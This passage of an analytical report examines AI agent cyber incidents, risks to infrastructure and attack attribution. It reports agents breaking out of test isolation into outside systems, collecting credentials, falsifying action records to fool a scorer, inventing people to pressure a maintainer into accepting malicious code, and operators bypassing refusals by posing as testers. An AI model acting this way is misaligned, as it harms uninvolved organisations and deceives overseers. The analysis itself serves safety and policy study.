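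This is close to what TC260 describes, though "intention to attack" suggests a more settled purpose than the agents had. Wei writes, more precisely, that they formed intermediate goals, such as getting online or entering another company's system, but did not invent a final one. He rejects both the idea that the AI had become conscious and the excuse that someone had merely set up the isolation badly. Some of the intermediate goals drifted far from the task. OpenAI found agents that had stopped reasoning about their own tests and were collecting access and credentials because the group might find them useful.

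The agents also tried to falsify the record of their actions. At least a fifth of those METR studied showed interest in this, and about 7% succeeded in small trials. In the cases METR saw, they aimed to fool the automatic scorer, not their human supervisors, and Greenblatt adds that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. This is somewhat reassuring about their motives, but a falsified record can still mislead the people who read it.

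OpenAI attributes the behaviour partly to training, which had sometimes rewarded elaborate cheating. Its models also communicated through channels they were not supposed to use, adopted goals from one another too readily, and rarely gave up on impossible tasks.

METR's evidence on motive is good but limited. Its team spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning. It left much of the reading to other AI agents, which it calls "often-unreliable", and it could not run the main model itself. OpenAI defined the period and agreed with METR on seven questions. OpenAI could also remove confidential material, although METR says the company removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. The investigators did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.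 One of them, Ajeya Cotra, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that, in her personal view, the incident was a major warning shot and might be the last.

### The British test incident

Two weeks later, AISI had a smaller incident of its own. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

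AISI found no resulting harm, but said the agent had nearly succeeded in several cases and failed only because a person was careful. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, so the agent had not escaped from anything, and nobody had told it to leave outsiders alone. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", a good name for fulfilling a request by means that nobody wanted.

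When AISI published the report, it could not yet say whether the agent had taken its victims to be real or part of the exercise, because the evidence it had analysed by then was mixed.

### Readings at the United Nations and in China

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which advises governments through the United Nations, devoted its first thematic brief to the Hugging Face incident on 21 September. The brief's title refers to the risk of losing human control. *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026), from the local Shandong broadcaster 青州广电, reports that the panel stressed that the agents broke out of isolation, deceived evaluators and tried to hide their cheating, all without human instructions. METR's evidence indicates that the "evaluators" were mostly a scoring program. That week Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, told the Security Council that loss of control was moving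 from theory to reality.

Zeng Yi, a professor of AI at Renmin University in Beijing, gave the most careful Chinese reading. He told the broadcaster that AI has learned from the internet's many examples of people solving problems by immoral means. He said the agents meant no harm but used unacceptable means, which he considers the real danger of AI. This explanation fits METR's findings better than talk of a rebellion. Zeng also believed that good guardrails and outside supervision would have prevented most such cases. He did not trust companies to supervise themselves, since they do not fully understand the newest risks either, and he called for neutral bodies between companies and governments to check them.

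Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who attended United Nations meetings on the subject, said that discussion of human control had become more concrete because there were now real cases to investigate rather than mostly scenarios. Liu Dian of Fudan University compared the incident to a military exercise in which some participants left the training ground and attacked bystanders. He thought that public services such as traffic lights could in principle be attacked next, though not necessarily soon.

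Chinese media reacted earlier and less consistently. On 24 July, the official *Science and Technology Daily* (科技日报) reported what it called the first autonomous AI intrusion in history. Its article, *OpenAI模型失控，中国开源模型“救场”* (2026), has a headline that translates as "OpenAI model out of control, Chinese open-source model 'comes to the rescue'". The state magazine *Beijing Review* took a more general view in *Who's watching the machines?* (2026), calling the attack "a chilling first" and arguing that it had exposed a weakness in how the world governs AI security, since public concern had centred on familiar problems such as misinformation and biased algorithms.

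By September, the Chinese trade press was treating the incident as a practical matter for companies. Security experts interviewed for IT时报's *为了考100分AI决定自己“越狱”* (2026) said agents were putting new strain on protections built around accounts, permissions and network isolation. The newspaper concluded that before a company uses an agent, it should know what identity the agent has, whose authority it acts on, and whether anyone can step in when it misbehaves.

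Zeng sees the incident as a reason to supervise agents more closely, but Wei, influenced by rivalry with the United States, also sees it as a reason for Chinese developers to catch up. Wei regards the attack as a serious accident and as a sign that American models have begun to plan strategically. He argues that Chinese developers lack the demanding training environments that would teach their models to do the same, and that they also lack a way of turning accidents into training material.

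Much of the Chinese coverage treated the problem as something that had happened to an American company. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, considers the risk from China's own models. She notes that China has nearly 1,000 large language models and that researchers and policymakers there have acknowledged the risks. The models' lower ability offers some protection for now. 每日经济新闻 reported in August that Chinese models were clearly weaker at hacking than the leading American ones. Chinese developers are working hard to close that gap, which would remove the protection.

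### Weak safeguards, real victims

These incidents happened in tests that made bad behaviour more likely. OpenAI and AISI gave the models hacking tasks, some of which were impossible or seemed so, and removed protections that ordinary users cannot remove. The programmer Simon Willison found AISI's result "entirely unsurprising" because of these conditions. If he is right, the incidents are better evidence of careless testing than of how agents behave in ordinary use.

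OpenAI's figures partly support him. When the company later repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround its public ChatGPT models, the tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. The attack came without warning largely because OpenAI had not applied its system for monitoring its models' reasoning to these tests. OpenAI estimates that the system's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

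But the systems that the agents entered were real. Neither Hugging Face, nor Modal's customer, nor the volunteer whom AISI's agent tried to deceive had agreed to take part in a test. Outsiders, such as a hospital or power company in China, cannot know when an American company has reduced its safeguards, so the reduction is no comfort to them. METR has documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Most were presumably less serious than these two cases.

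In another case, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced in September that an OpenAI agent had entered a state-run portal for health insurance statistics without authorisation in June and had opened files that were not public. 青州广电 reports that OpenAI told the Australians only on 10 September, by writing to a public email address.

The objection therefore holds against the broad claim that agents with normal protections often attack strangers. AISI saw no clear indication of similar behaviour outside testing. But the objection fails against TC260's narrower claim, which already assumes weak limits, isolation and monitoring. Even a hundredfold reduction leaves some risk when a company starts tens of thousands of agents at once, as OpenAI did in July.

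Models with weak safeguards will also be used outside laboratories. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable ability soon. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its protections, and may do so for an innocent reason, such as testing the security of their own network. They would then be running a capable agent under much the same conditions as OpenAI did, but probably without a security team to notice when it went beyond its task.

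## How a computer intrusion becomes damage to infrastructure

An intruder in an electricity company's office network can read email and copy staff records without affecting the supply of electricity. Warnings about infrastructure often skip the steps between such an intrusion and a disaster. In the preface to Framework 3.0, TC260 writes that AI has ever closer connections to the real world and that risks in cyberspace are spreading into the physical one, but it does not explain there how the damage would come about. The full argument for catastrophic damage needs five premises:

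1. The attacker reaches operational technology, the computers that run pumps, turbines and switches.
2. The attacker understands the equipment well enough to make it do harm.
3. The attacker defeats the safety protection that works independently of those computers.
4. The attack hits many sites at about the same time.
5. Recovery is slow.

AI that operators have installed to run or maintain equipment can also cause damage if it fails or follows bad instructions. This route requires fewer assumptions than an outside intrusion, because the operators have already given the AI access.

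### Reaching the controls

Attackers do not need AI to reach operational technology. Before July 2026, intruders attacked water and wastewater plants in several parts of the United States, affecting the supply systems of dozens of small towns. According to CBINEWS's *自主AI攻击逼近“动能灾难”红线，关键基础设施安全拉响警报* (2026), a Chinese trade report, there is no evidence that they used AI. Most of the affected systems were small community systems whose programmable logic controllers, the industrial computers that switch pumps and valves, were connected directly to the internet with default or weak passwords.

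Chris Inglis, a former US national cyber director, said the attackers used flaws that people had known about for years. Owners had left them alone because they were minor and awkward to exploit. That was a reasonable gamble while attackers were short of time, but agents have plenty of it. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) describes attacks that quickly link several minor misconfigurations until the intruder has administrative control. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for all AI.)

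The FBI warned on 5 December that attackers had run AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, in several critical infrastructure sectors. Many of the recent attacks used ARTEX, a framework for automated penetration testing (breaking into a system to find its weaknesses). Four days earlier, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) confirmed that it had responded to "numerous" incidents involving such tools, some of them at critical infrastructure organisations (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*).

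These statements are good evidence that AI-assisted intrusions at such organisations have become common, but weak evidence that the intruders reached any machinery. The stages the FBI lists run from reconnaissance to data theft, and it counts government and law enforcement as critical infrastructure sectors, so a victim could be a police records office. The FBI also named no victims or attackers and announced no arrests (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*).

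### The July campaign against energy companies

The closest case to an AI attack on power supplies took place in Taiwan in early July 2026. The Israeli security company Dream found the attackers' working files, a 160-megabyte archive recording 12 waves of attack over about four days. The attackers' system, built from the open-source agent platforms Hermes and OpenClaw, ran up to eight agents at once, each with its own target or technique. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* reports that the system mapped 21 connected government systems, cracked 85 employees' accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed the attack on 13 August, according to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*.

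The operation then widened to government technology suppliers, a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. Accounts differ over what happened to the energy companies. SecurityBrief Asia writes that the campaign "moved into" them, and CBINEWS that the attackers compromised them. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* quotes Dream itself, which said the system was "scanning them all in parallel" for misconfigurations, exposed administration pages and exploitable flaws. Dream's wording is the safest guide, and it describes looking for a way in. It does not establish that the agents entered any of the energy companies or reached the controls of a power station.

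Even the figures for the government systems should be treated with some caution. Vectra AI's *Five AI attacks the same three blind spots* points out that they come from reports the attackers' own system wrote, although Dream checked one of the main results itself. A Dream spokesperson also said the research found no evidence of a confirmed breach at one organisation, which Dream declined to name.

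The campaign shows that agents can take over much of the search for targets. In the "Learning Cycles" of the attackers' system, agents searched vulnerability databases and security research for techniques that suited the target's infrastructure. People still had to build and tune the system, and they got round the models' refusals by presenting the work as authorised testing. It is unclear whether a person or an agent added the energy companies to the targets. That part of the campaign was misuse if a person added them, and an autonomous extension of the attack if an agent did.

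CyberScoop describes the attackers as suspected Chinese hackers, though neither Dream nor Taiwan has confirmed where they came from.

### Understanding the equipment

An intruder who can switch a pump on or off still has to know which change would do harm and when. According to CBINEWS, John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, said that industrial systems had been protected partly because only a handful of specialists understood them. Now, he said, attackers can have an AI agent learn the system and do the work for them. He expects groups a tier below the strongest states to gain abilities that only those states had.

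Hultquist is probably right about general knowledge, such as how a type of controller works and what commands it accepts. But an agent would have to learn the details of a particular plant from the plant's own files or by watching its network traffic. Two water works may use the same controller for different pumps, and no manual records which valve the staff replaced last year. Gathering these details is slower and gives defenders more chances to notice, but agents do this kind of patient reading well, so the premise is plausible and becoming more so.

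### Defeating the safety protection

Plants that handle high pressures, voltages or dangerous chemicals have safety systems that should work even if an attacker takes over the main controls. A mechanical relief valve, for example, opens at a set pressure whatever the computer commands. Tom Kellermann, who leads threat research at the security company TrendAI, predicts that weaponised AI will disable such systems in critical infrastructure and cause what he calls a kinetic catastrophe, meaning one with physical destruction.

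This is the weakest premise of the five. Kellermann was making a forecast. The July campaign and the attacks in the FBI's warning sought access and data, which falls far short of disabling a safety system. Skill with software also helps little against protection that contains no software. The premise is stronger where the protection is digital and shares a network with the controls, because one intruder could then reach both.

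An attack meant only to cut off the supply does not depend on this premise. Protection often works by shutting equipment down, so a plant that responds safely to hostile commands may still stop producing electricity. But the equipment survives, and staff can restart it once they have regained control. An outage lasting weeks is much harder to explain if no machinery has been destroyed.

### Many sites and slow recovery

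Malicious software spread to computers all over the world at once long before AI agents existed. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) describes two worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, that spread in 2017 and caused more than $14 billion in damage. Each was only a few hundred kilobytes and could not adapt to the systems it encountered.

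The worms cost companies billions, but they fall well short of a catastrophe by the standard Dubber and Lazar use. They adopt the legal scholar Richard Posner's definition of catastrophic risk, which requires enormous losses, often with a large part that money cannot measure. Their example of a catastrophe at the lower end of the scale is the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. A day without water in a few dozen towns also falls well short of this standard.

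A worm can spread widely because many computers share the same flaw. Similarly, the American water plants were easy targets because so many had left weak passwords on exposed controllers. A shallow attack, such as switching off whatever the intruder finds, can therefore reach many sites. A destructive attack is harder to repeat because the attacker has to learn the equipment and protection at each new plant. Agents could do this work at many plants in parallel, which is the best reason to think that AI strengthens the fourth premise. The July campaign did assign agents to several targets at once, but only to look for openings.

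Recovery time depends on the plant. Staff who can open valves by hand and work from paper records may restore the supply while the computers are still down. Dubber and Lazar write that existing infrastructure often lacks such a fallback, because of its cost or because operators trust their outer defences too much. They recommend manual overrides, offline recovery plans, and dividing networks so that an intruder in a water controller cannot reach the power supply. TC260 adds that when AI controls the equipment and its reasoning is opaque, operators may be unable to trace an error or correct it quickly. Both points are reasonable explanations of why recovery might be slow, but they do not measure how slow it would be.

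### Military cyber agents

Dubber, the lead author, and the philosopher Seth Lazar, both of the Australian National University, argue that the attacker most likely to cause a catastrophe is a weapon that a state has lost control of. They call it a military AI cyber agent, a fully autonomous system that plans and carries out cyber operations. States would design such agents to attack electricity, fuel and water supplies because threatening to cut these off is a strong means of coercion. They would also build them because an agent could act as a "cyber dead hand" that retaliates by itself after an enemy has destroyed the government or cut it off from the network. This use would appeal especially to smaller powers that cannot afford nuclear weapons. In the resulting race, states would deploy agents before testing them properly.

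A runaway tank eventually runs out of fuel and ammunition. Dubber and Lazar's main point is that software has no such limit. An agent that copied itself to machines in many countries could survive the loss of any one of them, and defenders could not be sure they had found every copy. (How defenders might remove such an agent is a question of containment.)

In 2025 they found no public evidence that any state had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind. They found that AI tools could already carry out each of the seven usual stages of a cyberattack largely alone, except the last, in which the attacker decides what to do with the access and does it. They thought the remaining work was mostly combining the tools. The July campaign in Taiwan partly supports this view. Its attackers combined open-source tools into a system that divided the work among agents and adapted during the operation,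 although people still had to build and tune it.

Dubber and Lazar answer three objections. The first is that autonomous agents are too brittle. They reply that cyberspace is easier to interpret than a battlefield because network traffic is labeled and follows set formats, and they argue that a program that adapts should do better than the crude worms that have already spread around the world. The second objection is that copying something as large as an AI model would expose the agent. They point to several thefts of hundreds of gigabytes that the victims failed to notice in time, and add that an agent could put full copies only on powerful, unmonitored machines. The third is that an international ban could work. They think it would fail because states could not verify it without revealing the security flaws they had found, and because code leaks far more easily than nuclear material.

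The reply about brittleness is convincing for the intrusion but weak for the damage. An agent can learn from the labels on network traffic where a command is going, but not how the water pressure will change if a pump carries it out. The paper's worked example has the same gap. In it, an agent attacks a country's electoral commission and wipes the voter rolls and their backups. It strikes eight days before the vote because it has learned that the commission prints the rolls a week before the vote. The attack is clever, but it targets an office's records, and printed rolls could defeat it. Dubber and Lazar name electricity, fuel and water as the likely targets but do not trace an attack through the equipment and its protection in any of them.

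They also admit that a large model split among distant machines would face delays and limited bandwidth. They expect engineers to solve this within a few years, at least if a rich state funds the work. Their argument therefore supports keeping such weapons out of service more strongly than it supports a forecast of mass blackouts.

### OpenClaw and industrial control

The most detailed Chinese warnings about physical damage concern AI that companies install themselves. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that operates a computer by following instructions in ordinary language. Chinese users call it the "AI lobster" after its logo. In early 2026, China's main cloud platforms all offered one-click installation.

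On 10 March 2026, CNCERT warned that OpenClaw's default security settings were "extremely fragile" and that an attacker who found a way in could easily take over the whole system (China Daily, 2026). Someone could also hide instructions in a web page to make the agent reveal the keys to its user's system. For sectors such as finance and energy, CNCERT thought the consequences could range from leaked business data to the disruption of entire operational systems (CGTN, 2026). heise online's *AI bot hype in China* adds that government bodies, state-owned companies and banks were advised not to install OpenClaw on work devices.

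Two days later, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Center explained how the agent could damage a factory. In a notice published by Huanqiu as *国家工业信息安全发展研究中心发布关于工业领域OpenClaw应用的风险预警通报* (2026), the center said that companies were adopting OpenClaw at a growing pace in design, production and maintenance. Some might install it on operator stations, where staff run the process, or on engineering stations, where they set up the controllers. The agent needs extensive permissions to be useful there. The center warned that, with those permissions, the agent could ignore an operator's legitimate orders and issue wrong commands, which could scramble settings, stop a production line, destroy equipment or cause an accident.

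The centre also described how an outside attacker could exploit OpenClaw. Researchers had found more than 80 flaws in it, and a company that kept the default settings might expose the agent's control page to the internet. An attacker who took over the agent could use it to explore the internal network and attack other machines. An agent on an engineering station would give the attacker two of the five premises, because it already has access to the controls and the files on the station explain the equipment.

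The centre advised companies to put OpenClaw in an isolated zone and never to connect it directly to an industrial control network. It also advised them to deny the software system-level permissions as a rule, with exceptions only after a security assessment and formal approval. Following this advice would remove most of the danger of physical damage to a factory. The centre named no factory where an agent had broken anything, so its notice is evidence of what it thought possible and of how quickly companies were adopting the software.

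Other governments have similar worries. CSA Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) says that autonomous agents increase productivity but bring serious security risks. Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* describes a joint guide by several countries' cyber agencies on adding AI safely to operational technology.

Two months after the Chinese warnings, the government's May guidelines encouraged using agents in power dispatch and similar work. The two positions are partly compatible, because OpenClaw is a general-purpose program that does whatever its user asks, whereas a grid company can build an agent that can do only a few things. But the centre also objected that agents that make their own decisions are poorly suited to industrial work, and that objection applies to purpose-built agents too.

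Chinese laboratory work gives some reason to take that objection seriously. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (aisafetychina, 2026) summarises a study by Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile that gave ten leading models tasks they could complete only by doing something malicious. Eight misbehaved in more than 65% of cases. Researchers at Fudan University found that weaker agents did harm through incompetence, while stronger ones disguised their misconduct as legitimate work. These tests deliberately put agents in difficult situations, so the rates are weak evidence of how often agents would misbehave in the routine operation of a power station. But the results suggest that a power company cannot rely on a more capable model to solve the problem.

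### Failures that spread from machine to machine

TC260 discusses cascading failures, in which one fault causes others, under embodied AI, meaning AI that senses and acts through a physical body such as a robot or vehicle. Clause 2.2.2(d) of Framework 3.0 covers groups of these machines in warehouses, on production lines, in drone swarms and on roads where vehicles exchange data with roadside equipment. TC260 warns that a single machine out of control, a flaw in the rules for coordinating the machines, or a hostile machine that has joined them could disrupt the whole group. This could cause a series of accidents or paralyze the whole system. A group might also fail without any faulty machine, because it can behave in ways that none of its members would alone.

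An attacker might not have to break into a computer to cause damage. TC260 notes in clause 2.2.2(a) that sensor interference, false signals and sudden changes of light can each make a machine misjudge its surroundings. If a vehicle shares that misjudgement with the rest of its fleet, the whole fleet may react to an obstacle that is not there.

This is a sound account of how a local fault could become a large one, and it offers another way to satisfy the premise about many sites. But TC260 does not say how likely such a cascade is or what would stop it. A warehouse with an emergency stop on every robot is much safer than one where all the robots depend on a central controller. The clause is about robots and vehicles, so it does not show that AI in a power grid would fail in the same way. According to aisafetychina, a separate TC260 report on agents treats cascading failures among software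 agents as one of several near-term dangers.

In *SoK*, a survey from Australia's national science agency, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to infrastructure in general. They group the ways advanced AI changes the risk into five categories: it gives attackers and defenders new abilities, opens new ways in through data and suppliers, spreads failures between systems, weakens human control, and strains an organisation's capacity to respond. They stress that these effects act together. For instance, if many operators depend on one supplier's model, a hidden flaw in it exposes them all at once, even if their networks are not connected.

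The main example is an electricity transmission company that uses an AI assistant to diagnose faults and plan maintenance. An attacker corrupts one of the sources that the assistant reads, such as a supplier's technical advice. During an emergency, the assistant recommends a switching action that is dangerous but looks routine, and a tired operator accepts it. The change might alter the grid's protection settings and put more stress on neighbouring systems. Because an authorised employee makes the change, the attacker doesn't need to access the grid's controls or defeat its protection. Other automated tools then reuse the false information, which delays the repair.

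The example is hypothetical, and the survey, a qualitative synthesis, does not estimate how often such a chain of events would occur. Its five categories are so broad that almost any accident in a plant that uses AI would fit several. A single alert operator or a second check on changes to protection settings could stop the chain of events.

The FBI advises organisations to require human validation before an AI tool that reads untrusted outside information can change system settings. The grid example shows a limit of this common safeguard, because a human validated the change. Thapa and colleagues therefore recommend what they call bounded deployment, which keeps human approval but also limits what the assistant can reach and gives operators a way to undo its actions.

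## Attribution: deciding who or what carried out an attack

If an intruder cut the power to a Chinese city, the government would have to decide whom to hold responsible, perhaps within hours. A foreign state's operation, a criminal group's extortion and an American company's escaped test agent would call for very different responses. Attribution means establishing which machine, program, person, organisation or state is responsible for an attack. It involves four questions, and answering one does not settle the others:

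1. Which machines sent the commands?
2. Which AI model, if any, did the work?
3. Which person or organisation was running it?
4. Which state, if any, is answerable?

Network records usually show the last computer an attack passed through, but attackers rent or hijack computers in other countries. In August 2025 a Chinese industry association accused the US government of attacking China through Germany, South Korea, Singapore and the Netherlands, according to the Chinese ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on cases of cyberattacks* (2025). By the association's account, a server's location is weak evidence of who is using it.

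Once investigators identify the model used in an attack, they know which company may hold records of the attack and whose safeguards failed. The model is almost no evidence of the attacker's nationality, however, since Chinese-speaking operators have used American models against Chinese victims.

The third question is harder when a few people run many agents. In *When AI Agents Attack*, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) give the example of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents where about 17,000 people ran more than 1.5 million accounts. They argue that such conditions make identity, authorship and accountability much harder to trace.

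Identifying a hacker by name and address may not settle the fourth question, whether a state is responsible. Under the usual rule of international law, a state is responsible for the actions of private individuals when they act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Contracts and payments are more likely than code to provide evidence of this. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes a Chinese contractor group whose internet domains the US Justice Department seized in August 2026. The group worked for a company in Nanjing whose clients included the Ministry of State Security and the Chinese military. Such a client list is directly relevant to whether a state is responsible, but in this case it comes from the US government, which is making the accusation.

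### What AI does to the usual clues

Investigators have long relied on an attacker's tools, skill, working hours and language. AI weakens all four.

Investigators used to be able to identify a group by its own malicious software, because writing it took time and the group reused it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes operators who relied mostly on open-source tools that anyone can download. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group that still had its own software, but its AI agents checked whether security products detected the software and rebuilt it until they no longer did.

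A sophisticated attack used to suggest that a state was responsible, because states could pay for teams of specialists. Anthropic now writes that "sophistication has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". In one of its cases, a lone French-speaking activist used Claude to develop a previously undocumented attack on WordPress sites and broke into at least four of them.

An attacker's working hours can reveal a time zone, but AI agents can keep working while their operators are away. A Chinese-speaking group in the same report had agents that searched for software flaws in this way. In the campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, an agent might work for one to four hours before a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work and approving the next step. The times of those approvals could still show that person's working day, but they would be in the AI provider's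 or attacker's records, while the victim would mostly see the agent's traffic.

Language is now easy to fake because an attacker can have a model write its notes in any language. Even genuine Chinese notes show only that the operator speaks Chinese, not who employs them. Hunt.io, a company that tracks attackers' servers, found a Chinese-speaking operator whose deepest intrusion was into the government of Fengtai, a district of Beijing. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026) reports that the operator took 822 staff account records, Windows credentials and some patient documents. An investigator who treated the language as a sign of Chinese state backing would have to explain why the state would steal from one of its own district governments.

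### When the provider has no logs

AI also creates a new source of evidence, because a company that hosts a model can see an attacker's requests and may know who paid for the account. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, notes that the operators in the 2025 campaign risked exposure by using Anthropic's product. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on his own hardware avoids that risk, because no provider has logs of his requests.

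Many attackers do not go that far and use Chinese models through the developers' online services, so the developers presumably have some record. Lee complains that these companies do not report criminal use of their products, which makes such attacks harder to trace than ones that use Claude or ChatGPT. Dream had the attackers' files from the July 2026 campaign in Taiwan but still could not determine which model the attackers had used.

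Attribution is still possible without the provider's evidence. Lee also mentions TeamT5, a Taiwanese company that saw Chinese groups more than double their volume of attacks after giving some of the work to DeepSeek and other open models. TeamT5 still described the groups as state-affiliated. A new attacker would be harder to identify because there would be no history to compare.

American providers' logs can also be misleading. According to Anthropic, criminals steal the keys that give customers access to AI models and use them to run attacks, so the activity appears to be the customer's. The French-speaking activist did this for a month, rotating the keys to blend in with their owners' traffic. The operator in the Fengtai case sent requests through private relays, one of which ran software that pools several AI subscriptions behind a single address. Some buyers do not know which model they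 are using. One group that Anthropic investigated sold cheap access to "Claude" but secretly passed its customers' requests to a different model.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an intruder has broken into a regional electricity company and copied its control-room manuals. Investigators consider three hypotheses: a state operation, a criminal group, and a runaway AI agent that nobody sent. These can overlap, since a state could lose control of its own agent. Every number in this example is invented. Before looking at the evidence, the investigators think a state operation is 50% likely, a criminal group 40% and a runaway agent 10%, or odds of 5 to 4 to 1.

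The investigators then find code written by AI, common open-source tools and activity at all hours. Suppose each hypothesis would produce these clues 80% of the time. To apply Bayes' rule, the standard way of revising a probability, they multiply each starting probability by the chance of seeing the evidence if that hypothesis were true. The products are 0.40, 0.32 and 0.08, which add up to 0.80. Dividing each by 0.80 gives 50%, 40% and 10%, the same probabilities they started with. Finding more clues that are equally likely under every hypothesis would not change these probabilities either.

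Next, the manuals appear for sale on a criminal forum. This fits a criminal group much better than it fits the alternatives:

| Hypothesis (all numbers invented) | Before the sale | Chance of a sale if true | After the sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| State operation | 50% | 10% | 17% |
| Criminal group | 40% | 60% | 82% |
| Runaway agent | 10% | 1% | under 1% |

A state operation is still possible, because spies can pose as thieves. Suppose the investigators had instead found an AI company's test log in which no person named the victim, and that such a log had a 50% chance of turning up if an agent had run away and a 1% chance otherwise. The probability of a runaway agent would then rise from 10% to about 85%.

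The same arithmetic shows how AI makes skill weaker evidence of who carried out an attack. Suppose advanced attacks were once ten times as common in state operations as in criminal ones. Seeing one would have raised the odds that the attacker was a state rather than a criminal from 5:4 to 50:4. If criminals with AI now produce such attacks almost as often, so that the ratio falls from 10 to 1.2, the odds rise only to 6:4.

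When the evidence is this weak, the conclusion depends on how likely each explanation seemed beforehand. An official in Beijing who is nearly certain of American hostility and an American official who suspects a laboratory accident could read the same technical report and each find their view confirmed. This is one argument for a direct line between the two governments.

### Three attributions to Chinese operators

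In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It confirmed that a handful of the attacks succeeded. The operators bypassed Claude's refusals by claiming to be testing defences for security companies. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and called the group "Chinese state-sponsored".

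Anthropic had good evidence for the second question because it could see the accounts and their requests to Claude. It published no evidence for the fourth. Its report describes the operation as well resourced and professionally coordinated but does not explain what connects the group to the Chinese state. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) notes that Anthropic had "high confidence" in this finding but did not disclose how it had identified the hackers or name their targets. According to SmartBrief's *The agentic shift*, security researchers also complained that the report lacked the usual technical indicators, such as network addresses and malware samples, which outsiders would have needed to check the claim.

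Anthropic may have had good reasons for secrecy, such as protecting victims or its detection methods. But if its unpublished case for a state sponsor was based partly on the group's resources and coordination, its later warning about sophistication weakens that part of the case.

Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse is more specific about the people involved. It describes GTG-10007, a group of Chinese-speaking operators who probably lived in Changsha, the capital of Hunan province. Anthropic identified two of them as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. One had interned at the Chinese security company Sangfor and was interviewing for a job in offensive operations at another, QiAnXin. The group targeted about 50 organisations and built an automated system that found previously unknown flaws in a major security product.

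Anthropic calls this "a sustained espionage operation" but does not say that a state ordered it. Some evidence, such as the reconnaissance of foreign governments and a system that collected public material on the US military, suggests a state customer. That fits less well with the operators' hands-on intrusions, which all targeted victims in China. The operators could have been contractors, students building a portfolio, or both at different times. Anthropic does not explain how it identified the two students, so outsiders cannot check the identification, though it does not claim to know who, if anyone, employed them.

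Hunt.io drew its evidence from attackers' servers and had no access to an AI company's accounts. In June 2026 it searched for machines with the same network fingerprint as a known piece of malware. It found 13, nearly all newly reported and in Hong Kong. One had a directory of 2,431 files open to the internet, with logs, stolen source code, attack scripts and copied login pages. According to *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026), the logs showed that a DeepSeek model did the reasoning while Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, carried out the commands. The operators had broken into government systems in Afghanistan and Thailand and into two companies in Taiwan.

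Hunt.io published server addresses and digital fingerprints of the malicious files, which other researchers can compare with their own records. To judge who the operators were, it relied on notes in Simplified Chinese, servers in Hong Kong and targets of likely interest to Chinese intelligence. These clues are weaker because anyone can rent a server in Hong Kong, and the operators also targeted payment companies, which would interest criminals. Hunt.io concluded that the evidence was consistent with attackers based in China but declined to name a group.

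Deepwatch, another security company, was less careful and labeled its account of the campaign "Chinese State-Sponsored", a claim Hunt.io had not established. A reader who saw both accounts might wrongly count Deepwatch's as confirmation of Hunt.io's.

### Logs that agents leave behind

AI can also create evidence. Agents often keep notes on their work so they can resume it later, and investigators can learn a great deal if they find them. Human hackers have much less reason to keep such detailed records. Anthropic found that in the 2025 campaign, Claude kept structured records of the services it discovered, the credentials it took and the progress of each attack.

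Unit 42, the research arm of the American security company Palo Alto Networks, was able to build one of its cases only because an AI agent made a mistake. The operator had asked his agent, which ran on DeepSeek, to start a file server. The agent started it in his home directory, which exposed his whole workspace, including access keys, target lists, command history and the agent's own session logs. Unit 42 linked the material to a person in the southern Chinese city of Zhuhai who uses the names knaithe and KnYuan. It concluded that the agent had left evidence that manual work would not have produced.

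The logs also showed which work the agent did and which the operator did manually. The agent looked for vulnerable systems in China and tried unsuccessfully to break into several. The operator's manual attacks succeeded, including the theft of data from three organisations. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes another open server, whose logs recorded more than 900 successful attacks by an operation that used Claude Code and OpenClaw.

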